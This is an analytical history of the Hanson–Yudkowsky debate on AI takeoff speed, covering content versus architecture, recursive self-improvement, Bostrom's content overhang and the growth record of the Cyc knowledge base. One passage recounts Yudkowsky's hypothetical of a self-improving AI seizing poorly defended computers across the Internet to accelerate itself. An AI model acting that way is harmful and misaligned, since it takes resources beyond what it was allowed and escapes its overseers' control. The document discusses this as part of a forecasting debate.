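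Finally, Hanson argues that most AI successes come when computers get cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and that most recent ones came from integrating many small contributions. He cites Watson, the IBM system that had just beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig's case that large amounts of data work better than elegant theories. These examples do show that architecture gets too much credit. But cheap computing isn't content either, and if it drives progress, a team that can buy much more of it than its rivals might pull ahead without a new idea. Norvig's data is content, but nobody hand-coded it, so the amount available could grow much faster than what Lenat's coders could enter by hand.

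A reader's comment under the post raises a different objection. If the best human researcher has H insights a week, the first AI researcher to do better might have 10H or 100H, and the AI's owner could gain a large lead even if each insight is small. Hanson's five reasons are about the size of insights, so they don't answer this. To answer it, he would need to add that several teams would get such an AI at about the same time, or that a team could not keep its AI's insights to itself.

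### Trade in content

In 2008, Hanson gave his reasons for expecting this. He defines a system's content as its small modular features, which can be moved from one system to another, and its architecture as its most important and least modular features. He then imagines many AI developers with paying customers and mostly common standards, who share content. Each developer uses far more content than it could produce. A developer that kept its discoveries private and refused everyone else's would fall behind, and one that shared its discoveries would give up most of its lead.

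This requires common standards, and Hanson expects them to develop as they have for other technologies. New inventions first appear in many forms (he mentions steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes). People gradually learn what works. Popular designs then attract more users because they are popular, and anyone who sticks to an unusual standard is marginalized.

Yudkowsky objected that AIs with different architectures would in effect write their thoughts in different languages, so they could hardly trade those thoughts. Hanson thought this was true of academic AI, where people would rather write papers than build working systems, but much less true of commercial software. He argued that an effective cell, ecosystem or developed economy needs lots of good content as well as good structure. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the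 right mathematical architecture.

Elsewhere in the debate, Hanson listed factors that affect how far the leading competitor gets ahead. Information leaks and shared standards narrow the gap. It widens if success depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning one round supplies the resources to win the next. He thinks information leaked much more easily by the time of farming and industry, which is why those changes were less one-sided than the origin of life, where one form seems to have eliminated all others.

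Hanson's argument depends partly on his definition of content. If content is modular by definition, then saying that AIs will owe their abilities to content already implies that they will owe them to things they can exchange. But whether an AI's most valuable knowledge comes in separable pieces is a factual question that the definition can't settle.

His use of the word also shifted when Yudkowsky asked about babies, who seem to learn from raw data. Hanson answered that babies inherit a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that by "info" he meant anything within an architecture that helps a mind focus its attention well. That definition would include the expectations built into a good learning rule, so Hanson could count a major improvement in them as content, while Yudkowsky would call it an architectural insight. Counting more things as content makes Hanson's claim easier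 to defend but less useful for judging whether one team could find something decisive.

A leader may not need to trade at all. Hanson says that an AI will have to inherit large parts of the "vast human content heritage", but much of that heritage is in libraries. An AI that could read it would not have to offer its competitors anything in return, so trade would restrain it only where the content it needed was private or did not exist yet.

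### Fast growth without a runaway leader

Nothing in this requires content to arrive at a constant rate, and in Hanson's 2008 scenario its growth compounds. If K is the amount of content and c is a constant, the simplest version is

dK/dt = cK,

which makes K grow exponentially. How fast it grows depends on c, and the argument about trade puts no limit on c. It limits only how far one project can get ahead of the others.

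Hanson estimates the overall speed from economic history. He holds that no more than three bursts of mutual improvement among tools have substantially changed the world economy's growth rate in human history. Extrapolating from these changes, he suggested in 2008 that people should watch for another within the next century. The transition would take several years and leave the world economy growing two or three orders of magnitude faster. A hundredfold increase in the growth rate would shorten the sixteen-year doubling time to about two months, and a thousandfold increase would shorten it to about six days.

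So Hanson expected a transition that takes years, which is slow by the usual definition of takeoff, followed by an economy that could grow more in a few months than today's does in decades. Three past cases are weak evidence for predicting the date or size of a fourth.

Hanson also objects to faster scenarios for a reason that doesn't depend on how much content matters. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth with rare jumps to a higher rate. If you model only two factors that accelerate each other and leave out the rest, including diminishing returns, your equations may well show growth going to infinity. He wrote that a real takeoff requires the loop between the two to be much stronger than everything working against it.

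### Later statements

Hanson criticized the same scenario in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about an economy of brain emulations. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reproduces the passage, in which a local explosion begins when one AI and a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in software architecture.

In September 2019 Hanson told interviewers in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk. He argued that people would understand the problem better later, and that resources spent now would not be available then. He wanted a compelling reason to act early and had not heard one.

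Hanson's 2023 forecast, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, has the same structure as his 2008 one. From past trends, he projects a transition after which the world economy may double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. In 2023 he placed this transition in the next few centuries and expected it to take roughly a decade, whereas in 2008 he had spoken of the next century and several years. Doubling every three months would be sixty times the present rate, a little below the bottom of his earlier range, though "or faster" allows for more. He also argued that growth is steady between transitions because a single innovation is usually tiny compared with the world economy, which extends the earlier argument about small insights to the whole economy.

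Hanson kept to this position through the first years of large language models. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania sought him out after an alarming podcast appearance by Yudkowsky, and Hanson again thought a disaster from a fast takeoff unlikely. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, only partly fits his views. The models depend on huge amounts of content and computing power, which he had named in 2011 as the main sources of future abilities. But they get that content by a method much closer to the one he had called a fantasy than to Cyc's.

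By autumn 2026, Hanson was writing mostly about cultural drift, in which a society's values change without anything testing whether the changes are good. His September 2026 post *Don't Other AIs* discusses the human habit of treating outsiders as alien and does not change his growth forecast.

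## Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's case that a machine can gather its own knowledge

In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky allowed that the common sense Lenat wanted to give machines might be important, but he objected to how Lenat tried to supply it. Cyc's coders typed in conclusions that people had already reached, and Yudkowsky thought a machine needed whatever ability lets people reach them. A machine with that ability could collect its own knowledge, so the speed of hand-coding would no longer matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later added that a machine able to read could quickly absorb the enormous amount people have already written down.

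### The adding machine

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition* (November 2007) describes a world where people evolved the ability to add but don't know how they do it. Their engineers build calculators for numbers from zero to a hundred by entering sums one at a time, such as Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen. These calculators return an error for two hundred plus two hundred.

A complete table for those numbers has 10,201 entries, one for each ordered pair. Extending it to a thousand would take about a million entries, or ten years' work at 100,000 entries a year, the rate Lenat and Feigenbaum planned for Cyc's frames. At a steady rate of entry, the highest number the calculator could handle would grow only as the square root of the time spent. But a child who knows the hundred sums of single digits and the rule for carrying can add numbers of any length. The engineers' slow progress is therefore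 no guide to how fast things would go once somebody found the rule.

The experts in the story argue about how to get more sums into the machine. Some want to store enough of them to cover what everyone knows. Others want a calculator that learns sums by observing sets of apples, finds them on the Web, or learns them through a neural network whose workings nobody understands. Yudkowsky objects that none of the experts tries to find out what addition is.

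*Truly Part Of You*, which followed on 21 November, turns the complaint into a test of whether you could regain a piece of knowledge unaided if you lost it. If the calculator loses its entry for seven plus six, a person has to type it in again, whereas a child could count it out. The test gets stricter as more knowledge is deleted. Yudkowsky thought he could re-prove Pythagoras's theorem if he forgot every proof of it, but he was less sure that he would notice the theorem if he forgot that too. A still stricter test would also delete the idea of proof, which somebody once had to invent.

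The essay also applies the test to hand-coded knowledge. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had criticised programs that represented happiness as a state of mind by linking a symbol called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. If arbitrary labels such as G1073 replace the names, a reader can't tell whether the program is about happiness or hamburgers. The meaning came from the English names, and only a human reader could understand them. Smith raised a similar doubt about Cyc by asking whether a system can know about a world it takes no part in.

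The parable works for addition because infinitely many sums follow from one short rule, but nobody has shown that common sense follows from anything comparable. In *[SEQ RERUN] Truly Part Of You*, a later repost of the essay, a reader pointed out that you can't work out a stranger's first name by reasoning and have to get it from outside. Much of what Cyc's coders wrote down is more like a name than a sum. You can't deduce that engineers earn salaries, though you could easily learn it by reading or by living among people.

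Yudkowsky can accept this, because he counts the experiences that led someone to a belief as part of its source. A machine that could make those observations again would pass his test. But it would need experience as well as a good method, and the parable gives no reason to expect that experience to come quickly.

In his story, Yudkowsky mocks the ideas of having a machine read the Web and of training neural networks that nobody understands, but language models have since learned a good deal of arithmetic and common sense that way. This counts against his view that builders must first resolve their own confusion about intelligence, but it supports his view that a machine can acquire such knowledge without anyone entering it.

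### What Eurisko lacked

In November 2008 Yudkowsky gave his own explanation of why Eurisko stopped. It changed its heuristics either blindly, much as mutation changes genes, or by following a simple procedure in another heuristic. Neither method gets far in searching a very large space of possible programs. He said Eurisko lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the search.

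*Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, from the day before, defines an insight as "a chunk of knowledge" that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, with Newton's calculus as the main example. Yudkowsky contrasts this with imaginary creatures that evolve the ability to add five to things, then the ability to add six to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually their special cases cover almost everything they meet, so general addition would give them no further advantage. Evolution works this way because it tries small changes to what already exists, whereas a person can see what makes a solution good and use the same idea somewhere very different. If this diagnosis is right, a million more facts would have given Eurisko more to search through without improving how it searched.

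However, if an insight is a chunk of knowledge, then Eurisko was short of knowledge after all, as Lenat said. Lenat and Feigenbaum would accept this, since they classed strategies for reasoning as knowledge. They still disagree with Yudkowsky about which knowledge was missing. Lenat thought it was a vast number of everyday facts, while Yudkowsky thought it was something much more abstract. If Yudkowsky is right, counting entries is a poor way to forecast capability, because one entry might add more than the previous hundred thousand.

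Yudkowsky's diagnosis is less developed than Lenat's. He calls insight "that mysterious thing humans do" and doesn't explain how a program would acquire it. Lenat at least had a remedy that people could try. Haase's account of AM, in which a program stops when it can't work further on its own discoveries, is closer to Yudkowsky's than to Lenat's and has the advantage of identifying particular pieces of code.

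Hanson immediately objected in the comments that Yudkowsky was speculating about Eurisko while ignoring Lenat's own theory, which Hanson found plausible, and said Yudkowsky should at least explain why it was wrong. Yudkowsky replied with the titles of five of his earlier essays, including the two about the adding machine. Ten years before, he had answered the same point with "Lenat's wrong", adding that Cyc had failed all its major goals and that a semantic net, a web of named symbols joined by labelled links, could not hold common sense.

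The essays therefore answer Hanson about Cyc but barely answer him about Eurisko. They explain why a store of typed-in facts might never become intelligent, but they don't show that Lenat was wrong about Eurisko's methods. Cyc's failures don't show this either, because Cyc was a different program.

### Recursion

Yudkowsky's other main argument is about what happens when a system improves itself. In 1998 he told Hanson that human history is a poor guide to this, because evolution made people smarter, and smarter people built up culture and grew in number, but their intelligence did not speed up evolution or improve their brains. He described this as "A" being optimized by "B", whereas a self-improving AI would be "C" optimizing itself.

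Yudkowsky wrote the difference as an equation. Let y be the level of intelligence, y' the rate at which it rises, and P the progress that some process produces. In the human case y' = P(evolution) or y' = P(technology), and something other than y sets the pace. For a self-improving AI,

y' = P(y),

so the pace depends on the level the AI has already reached. In the same notation, the linear-rate argument makes y' a constant set by human coders. It treats the AI as a product of someone else's work throughout, even when the AI has become better at that work than they are.

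He used the equation only to show what was wrong with other people's analogies, and said he would bet all his worldly possessions that an AI would not follow it. It couldn't have served as a forecast, since it doesn't specify what P is. He based his own projection on how such an AI might work. He expected the hardest part to be getting it to form symbols, and the next bottleneck to be architectural design. After that it would reach human intelligence, and then, in a passage he labelled as guesses, a "sudden snap of optimization" would carry it very far above that level. He projected no further because he thought everyone else's projections rested on flawed assumptions and his own presumably did too.

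By December 2008 he had a more general claim, which *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises: a process that is good at improving other things, when turned on itself, should either flatline or "FOOM". He reasoned from two cases in which the improver stayed roughly constant. Steady natural selection improved hominid brains at a roughly linear or accelerating rate. Human brains, which hardly changed, then produced roughly exponential growth in knowledge. He argued that it would be strange to see the same curves if the improver had been getting better too, because each improvement would lead to either fewer and fewer others or more and more. Progress at a comfortable human speed would require diminishing returns of almost exactly the right strength.

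In one of Yudkowsky's examples, self-improvement levels off. An optimizing compiler translates a program into machine code that does the same thing faster, and it can do this to itself. Normally a second pass changes nothing. But suppose the compiler always runs out of time before trying every optimization, so that a faster version finds more speedups. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the second brings the total to 24% and the third to 24.8%. Each pass leads to another gain, but only a fifth as large as the last, so the total never exceeds 25%. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko had stopped for the same general reason, because its improvements led to too few new ones.

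Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, borrows the symbol k for this ratio from nuclear physics. In a reactor, k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to by splitting atoms. In self-improvement, k is loosely the amount of further improvement that each improvement yields, so the compiler's k is 0.2. Enrico Fermi's team built the first working reactor in 1942 by piling up layers of uranium and graphite. With 57 layers and the control rods mostly out, k reached 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same k on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

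Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent. He uses k to separate three views of what an AI would gain from working to improve itself.

- In a fizzle, k is below 1. An AI that puts in an amount of work w gets back only log(w). With natural logarithms and w at 1,000, the return is 6.908. Reinvesting that raises it to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Millions of artificial John von Neumanns would do only a little more than one.
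- In a combustion, k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. AIs take over more and more of the work, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it.
- In an explosion, k is well above 1, and the AI can make its gains quickly by rewriting its software or getting more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

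He bases his argument for the explosion on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution did not need exponentially more effort for each gain in ability. He admits in a footnote that this is "incredibly oversimplified". Even if the argument is right, it concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains up to our level, and an AI's next improvement might be much harder or much easier.

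Recursion would be messier than all of this makes it sound. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, a later published conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that Yudkowsky's early writing relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction, optimisation applied to itself, and gave too little attention to how such abstractions get "messier" in the real world. Hanson had a related doubt in 2008. Yudkowsky had proposed that one competitor might pull ahead because of "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. Hanson replied in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate volume that he wasn't sure he understood the idea, and that he did not see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams building tools.

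Readers of the 2008 posts also disputed that self-improvement must either flatline or go foom. One wrote that if growth is proportional to the level already reached, the constant of proportionality can take any value, and there is no boundary between slow and fast. Another asked how Yudkowsky could disclaim quantitative predictions and still rule out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky answered that you can estimate how small a target is without predicting where a particular asteroid will go. He argued that the speeds people would find comfortable are a small target because most possible speeds are far slower or far faster.

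The reader replied that an AI's speed still depends on ours, because people will do all the early work of improving it, possibly for years, and even afterwards it will need the human economy to make its parts. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much more persuasive about a late stage, when the AI does most of its own research, than about how long it takes to reach that stage.

### Sudden supplies of computing and data

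Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI could also speed up abruptly without a better design. In an essay of 2 December 2008, he imagines an AI that runs on a thousand processors and calculates that it will need fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the Internet, or rents a great many legally. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times faster, the fifty years become five. Later improvements to its code also run on the added computers, so each one helps more in finding the next.

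Yudkowsky did not think every program could gather its own knowledge. He wrote that he would not fear Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

Two of his other suggestions concern knowledge more directly. One is that people don't make efficient use of the experimental data they have, so a better reasoner could learn new things from old results. He gives this only one sentence, but it challenges the idea that content arrives at a fixed rate, because the new content would need no new measurements. The other is that progress would jump when an AI became able to do AI theory as researchers do. His rough criterion is that it could rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook. It could then produce the sort of knowledge that improves its own design.

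Another commenter thought Yudkowsky expected an AI to sit in a cellar and think its way to a theory of everything. The commenter pointed out that the Internet would only give it existing knowledge. It could form plenty of hypotheses, but it would have to test them, and some tests need a particle accelerator. Unused data weakens this objection, but how much depends on how many questions the existing results can settle, which neither the commenter nor Yudkowsky tried to estimate.

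### Bostrom's content overhang

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as the quality-weighted effort going into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. Recalcitrance can differ between parts of a system, so an AI's algorithms might be very hard to improve while its content is easy to add to.

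Bostrom's example starts from TextRunner, a University of Washington program that existed at the time and extracted simple statements from hundreds of millions of web pages with very little understanding of them. He imagines a distant descendant that reads as fast as TextRunner and understands as much as a ten-year-old. At first it thinks quickly and has an excellent memory but knows very little, so overall it might be about as capable as a person. It then reads the Library of Congress in a few weeks. After that it knows far more than any human, and Bostrom counts it as at least weakly superintelligent.

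A content overhang is a stock of existing knowledge that a machine could absorb quickly once it can read. Bostrom accepts that content is important, so his argument is hard to answer for anyone who predicts a slow takeoff on that basis. It holds even if nobody can improve the architecture. He mainly changes Lenat and Feigenbaum's programme by assuming faster reading, which shortens their timeline from a decade to weeks.

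But reading can only teach a machine what people already know. The machine might still find connections between fields that no single reader would see. Beyond that, it depends on its own reasoning and experiments, so the overhang supports only a limited jump. Any further rise depends on how fast the machine can do research.

The jump also depends on the AI learning to read well late, because Bostrom's condition is that it reach human level without already having absorbed the material. A machine that reads badly at first and improves by reading more will use up much of the overhang before it reaches human level. Language models developed more like this, taking in a large share of the world's public text while they were still well below people at many tasks.

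### Yudkowsky in 2021

In September 2021 a participant in an online chat asked Yudkowsky how likely a very fast takeoff was, given that systems such as GPT did not look close to improving themselves. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* records that he thought reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than he had argued in 2008. He was very unpleasantly surprised by "how little architectural complexity is required" to get systems that generalise, and by how fast they improved with more computing power.

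Yudkowsky then gave up part of the argument he had made to Hanson in 2008, that recursive self-improvement, or something like it, would be what made rapid gains possible. He could now imagine people scaling a system up to human level and somewhat past it without self-improvement of that kind, so gains could be fast before any foom began. He also found it more plausible that AI would stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence. He still expected a foom eventually. He said an AI significantly beyond people in every respect would tend to foom, and he suspected that he would too if he could back up, branch and edit himself. Another participant doubted this because present learning algorithms might already be close to the best possible, in which case an AI reading its own code would find only marginal improvements.

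Yudkowsky's surprise fits Hanson's expectation that architecture would matter little at least as well as it fits a theory in which deep insights into design matter most, so it doesn't clearly count against Hanson.

Simple designs are also easier to copy. In the same chat, Yudkowsky expected that whoever first built a general AI would have between three months and two years before someone else did, partly because people would steal the code. In 2008, Hanson had listed such leaks among the things that keep a leader from getting far ahead. Yudkowsky did not find them reassuring, because he thought each additional group with the technology made a catastrophe more likely.

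## How fast knowledge was hand-coded into Cyc

Lenat and Feigenbaum said that the only way to find out whether hand-coding keeps up a steady pace was to build a very large knowledge base. Lenat led work on one, Cyc, from 1984 until his death in 2023, first at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and from 1995 at his own company, Cycorp. The published figures on its growth are patchy, but no other hand-coding project has run for so long on such a scale.

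### From an encyclopedia article to assertions

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) work through the first article they encoded, a three-sentence entry on coke. According to the entry, coke is a hard, grey, porous fuel left when bituminous coal is heated without air, and blast furnaces use it to extract metal from ore.

The coders began by creating a record for coke and filling in its colour, ingredients, hardness and porosity. When they tried out questions that a reader of the article should be able to answer, they noticed that coke is hard for a solid fuel but not compared with steel or diamond. They replaced the hardness entry with one that compared coke to other solid fuels. They also created records for coking and smelting, which mentioned further concepts, such as heating, that needed records too.

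Next, the coders moved each fact to the most general record for which it was true. Much of what they had entered about smelting applied to any chemical process, so they moved it to the record for chemical processes or a more general one. Then they wrote down what the article took for granted, such as that half a lump of coke is still coke, that people class things as fuels because of what they do, not how they look, and that most processes start at some time and stop later. Each of these facts could need explaining in turn, but they found that the explanations soon ended in everyday physics, economics and human motives.

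The plan was to treat about 400 very different articles this way, then have 10 to 50 lightly trained people encode the other 30,000 or so by copying and editing the encodings of similar articles. Lenat and colleagues assumed one paragraph per person per day, which came to about 150 person-years. In 1985 an average article required dozens of new common-sense records. They guessed the number would fall to about one record per ten articles after the first few thousand articles, because an article on panthers would need little that the article on lions hadn't already required.

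### Size and effort

Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, reported about half a million entries in the knowledge base. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported about a million hand-coded axioms, which took 100 person-years of work. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project gives the largest total, 30 million rules, which took 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The table adds some counts from the years between. Its effort figure for 2001 is estimated from the $60 million that Cyc had cost by 2002 and Liu's figure of about $100,000 per person-year.

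| Year | Reported size | Person-years so far | Average per person-year | Average per calendar year since 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 0.5 million entries | not reported | unknown | about 100,000 |
| 1995 | 1 million axioms | 100 | 10,000 | about 90,000 |
| 2001 | 1.5 million assertions | about 600 | about 2,500 | about 90,000 |
| 2015 | 15 million assertions | not reported | unknown | about 500,000 |
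| 2017 | 24.5 million assertions | well over 1,000 | below 24,500 | about 750,000 |
| 2022 | 30 million assertions | 2,000 | 15,000 | about 800,000 |

The number of assertions added to Cyc each year looks steady until 2001. It then rises sharply, averaging about 1.4 million a year between 2001 and 2022.

The rate per person-year was 10,000 up to 1995, fell to about 1,000 between 1995 and 2001, and then rose to about 20,000. The lifetime averages for 1995 and 2022 are fairly close, even though the rate varied twentyfold between periods. Hiring doesn't explain the later rise, because on these estimates the project used about 80 person-years per year between 1995 and 2001 and about 70 afterwards.

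These person-years also include work other than entering facts. In 1995 Lenat said most of the effort had gone into codifying knowledge, but Cycorp's staff later spent much of their time on contracts. In 2005 he said perhaps half of the company's funding went to work that moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go. So the low figure for the late 1990s probably understates how fast the coders worked.

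Liu describes the growth as roughly exponential, with a doubling every six years. If so, Cyc would reach 100 million assertions in about 2032. At the average rate since 2001, it would take until the 2070s. There are too few counts to tell which projection is better, and both projections depend on the counts measuring the same thing.

### What the counts leave out

The three units in the table are not equivalent. An entry in 1989 was part of a record with labelled slots, and an axiom in 1995 was a sentence in formal logic. Lenat's team had changed the language they wrote in between those dates because slots were awkward for facts like "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", and they had to re-enter much of the knowledge by hand. The increase from half a million to a million therefore includes work done twice and leaves out whatever they discarded.

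Even within one language, the number of assertions depends on how coders write them. In Lenat's example, Cyc's coders covered a thousand occupations with a thousand rules such as "Surgeons are doctors", plus one assertion that professions are mostly separate unless one is a kind of the other. They could have replaced that one assertion with another million rules such as "Surgeons are rarely masons", which would have doubled the size of the knowledge base without adding any knowledge. Lenat called the exact count a red herring. He also excluded from it several million assertions that Cyc had inferred and stored. Later totals don't separate inferred assertions from hand-written ones, so some of the growth after 2001 may not have been written by hand.

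The counts for 2015 and 2017 don't fit together well either. They imply that Cyc gained almost five million assertions a year, over three times its average since 2001. A change in the counting method seems more likely. But the higher figure has some support. In 2019 Lenat said that 120,000 new assertions for a hospital project made up half a percent of the knowledge base, which implies a total of 24 million.

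The time per assertion varied greatly. Lenat's team estimated that one rule took about 80 minutes, including getting the knowledge from an expert and testing the result. At that pace, a person working 2,000 hours a year would write about 1,500 rules. But in a database on terrorism that Cycorp built in the 2000s, a lightly trained analyst filling in forms could enter up to 100 assertions an hour, or 200,000 a year. Most of those were facts such as a group's founding year.

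Most of the assertions added to Cyc after 2001 cannot have been carefully hand-coded rules. At 80 minutes each, all 28.5 million would have taken 19,000 person-years, and the project had about 1,400. That was enough time for at most about two million rules at that pace.

It may be fair to apply the constant-rate premise only to those slow rules and treat the rest as filler, but a single estimate of 80 minutes can't show whether the pace changed over the decades.

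### Whether each new fact took less work

In 1989 Lenat claimed that "it requires less and less work to enter each new fact". The coders had to build every concept from others already in Cyc, so they couldn't enter the fact that an animal lays eggs in water until Cyc had concepts of eggs, water and so on. One new fact could therefore require adding dozens of others when the knowledge base was small, but fewer as it grew, because most of the necessary concepts were already there.

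Cyc also helped coders expand it. When a coder copied a record to edit it, Cyc guessed at the changes. It flagged conflicts and gaps, and its search for analogies sometimes found two records that held the same knowledge under different names.

Lenat was so confident of this that he forecast a tenfold increase in entries by mid-1990 and another by the end of 1994, to about 50 million. The second increase would have required about ten million entries a year, a hundred times the rate until then. He evidently no longer expected the constant rate that he and Feigenbaum had proposed two years earlier. But the 1995 total was a fiftieth of his forecast, and the table shows no speed-up before 2001.

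One reason may be that a correct fact needed more work than the coders had expected, because it might hold only in some contexts. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. At first the coders put all assertions into one common pool, stripped of context as far as possible. Later they had to assign each assertion to the contexts in which it held. By 2010 Cyc had over 20,000 contexts, some of them fifty levels down in a hierarchy. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, who examined the version released to researchers, reported that choosing the right one could easily take a trained person several minutes. Lenat and Feigenbaum had predicted in 1987 that this kind of search would take time.

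Cyc's assertions cost about $40 each up to 2001 and an average of about $5 each after that. According to Liu, the cost fell another sevenfold around 2015, to about 70 cents. This could be the saving that Lenat predicted, 25 years late. But Liu suggests that most of the newer assertions served particular commercial customers and were easier to write. A company's written rules take less effort to formalise than people's intuitions about fruit and vegetables.

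A better test would be the 1985 one, which counts the new common-sense records that each new article requires, because adding unnecessary records can't improve the result. Lenat's 1989 and 1995 papers do not report this count.

### The crossover that kept moving

In 1989 Lenat expected Cyc's own learning to overtake hand-coding at about the end of 1994. After this crossover, it would be cheaper to have Cyc learn mostly on its own and from online texts. The project had started in September 1984 and had always had a ten-year schedule, so he gave "September 1, 1994" as a tongue-in-cheek answer to the question in his paper's title.

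In November 1995 Lenat wrote that Cyc was "moving toward the transition point", and that he had high hopes for language understanding and machine learning in the next ten years. In 2001 he predicted that volunteers on the Internet would add ten million assertions in 2002 and bring the total to 100 million by 2007, about what he thought a typical person knows. He also predicted that by 2011 Cyc would have learned everything humanity knew, through reading and conversation, and would go on to run its own experiments. In 2015 he said that the preparation for independent learning was 95% complete, and in 2016 he spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc. Cyc still wasn't learning on its own when he died.

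The theory holds that learning takes off once a system knows enough. Changing estimates of how much is enough therefore damage the theory more than a date missed by a few years, which would be weak evidence against it. The 1989 forecast put the crossover at around 50 million entries. In 1991 Lenat put it at about ten million facts. In 1995 he wrote that the original plan had been for a critical mass of a million axioms. Cyc had 15 million assertions in 2015, so his 95% implies a threshold of about 16 million, and by 2022 Cyc had almost twice that. The changing units explain some of this variation, but nobody could have used these numbers to predict when the crossover would happen.

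### Volunteers and reading

Cycorp released a small part of its knowledge base in 2001 as OpenCyc. It withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, saying that people had come to confuse it with Cyc itself. In 2005 Cycorp launched FACTory, an online game in which players marked statements as true, false or nonsensical, or said that they didn't know, and scored points for agreeing with the majority. Lenat said that some people played for fifty hours a month. Liu looked for a figure for how much knowledge the game had produced and found none.

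A game like this can confirm facts, but a person or program still has to propose them. Programs were supposed to do that by reading text, which was much harder. In 1985, Lenat and colleagues considered the statement that grebes have small wings. The wings might be small in absolute terms, small compared with other water birds' wings, or small compared with the rest of the grebe. The researchers found six such interpretations, each of which needed its own kind of slot. In the article they were encoding, the statement meant that a grebe's wings are small for its body by the standards of water birds. A program that picks the wrong interpretation adds a false statement to the knowledge base, which can cause errors in later inferences.

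In 1994 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha reported that Cyc's grammar could handle about 75% of the sentences in the news stories of a typical issue of *USA Today*. When all the names were also in Cyc's knowledge base, it turned most of those sentences into formal statements as good as the ones its coders wrote. The coders kept entering knowledge by hand, which suggests that this result did not hold in general. In 2006 Cycorp described a system that found sentences on the Web, translated them into Cyc's language and checked them against Cyc's existing knowledge. Human reviewers judged about half of the results correct.

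Simpler methods could still add a lot of knowledge at once. In 2009, Sarjant and colleagues increased the common-sense knowledge in the research version of Cyc by 30%, using text patterns to propose facts and Cyc to check them. The knowledge base could therefore already grow without coders writing each fact, which the linear-rate argument leaves out. But this was a single addition, and it did not start the self-sustaining growth that Lenat had forecast.

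In Lenat's last paper, published in 2023, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed combining Cyc with large language models. They compared a language model to the right half of a brain and Cyc to the left. The model would supply fluency and pattern recognition, and Cyc would supply many-step reasoning that it could explain. They acknowledged that ChatGPT and Google's Bard often understood English better than Cyc did, and hoped such models could translate text into Cyc's language.

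According to the same paper, people still checked every axiom by hand before adding it, to make sure that it was normally true, stated generally enough and in the best context. As long as that rule stands, a better translator speeds up the work, but human checking still limits the pace. Even at one minute per axiom, a full-time checker could approve only 120,000 a year. That is eight times Cyc's lifetime average per person-year, but total output at that speed could grow only by adding checkers.

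### Too little knowledge or the wrong kind

Hanson acknowledged in 2011 that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong sort. Both explanations remain possible, and they affect the linear-rate argument very differently. If Cyc only needed more content, the speed of hand-coding might limit a machine's progress for a long time. But if the content was of the wrong sort, the pace of coding is little evidence of how fast machines can learn in general, because it comes from one method that didn't work.

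Some of Lenat's numbers support the first explanation. Around 1990, he and Guha estimated that they had encoded 0.1% of common sense in about a million assertions, and that Cyc would need 10% to 50% before it could learn for itself. That implies a threshold of 100 million to 500 million assertions, and the 30 million Cyc had in 2022 would be 3% of common sense. But this is hard to reconcile with Lenat's claim in 2015 that 15 million was nearly enough.

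Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, leans towards the second. In *Logic, Math and AI*, he calls Cyc a magnificent experiment that showed, if nothing else, the importance of "frameworks beyond logic alone". He says he never managed to use Cyc himself, so he is judging the approach more than the system's performance. Liu suggests, more specifically, that much of what ordinary sentences convey can't be translated into a language like Cyc's. Smith's doubts about explicit statements support a similar conclusion.

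A single mistake seldom shows whether Cyc just needed more hand-coded facts. Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after being melted. Its coders had entered the rule that bronze stays bronze when it melts, but not the rule that a statue has to keep its shape. One view is that Cyc lacked a fact, which a coder could add in about an hour. The other is that no list of such facts will ever be long enough, because a person can picture the bronze melting and doesn't need the rule.

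A third possibility is that Cyc had the right knowledge but couldn't use it quickly enough. Cycorp turned off Cyc's most general inference engine in 2010 because the system ran faster without it. From then on, Cyc relied on more than a thousand specialised engines, and it could miss a conclusion that followed from its assertions if none of the engines suited the problem. Such a failure would be a fault in the architecture, and more hand-coding could make it worse by giving the engines more to search.

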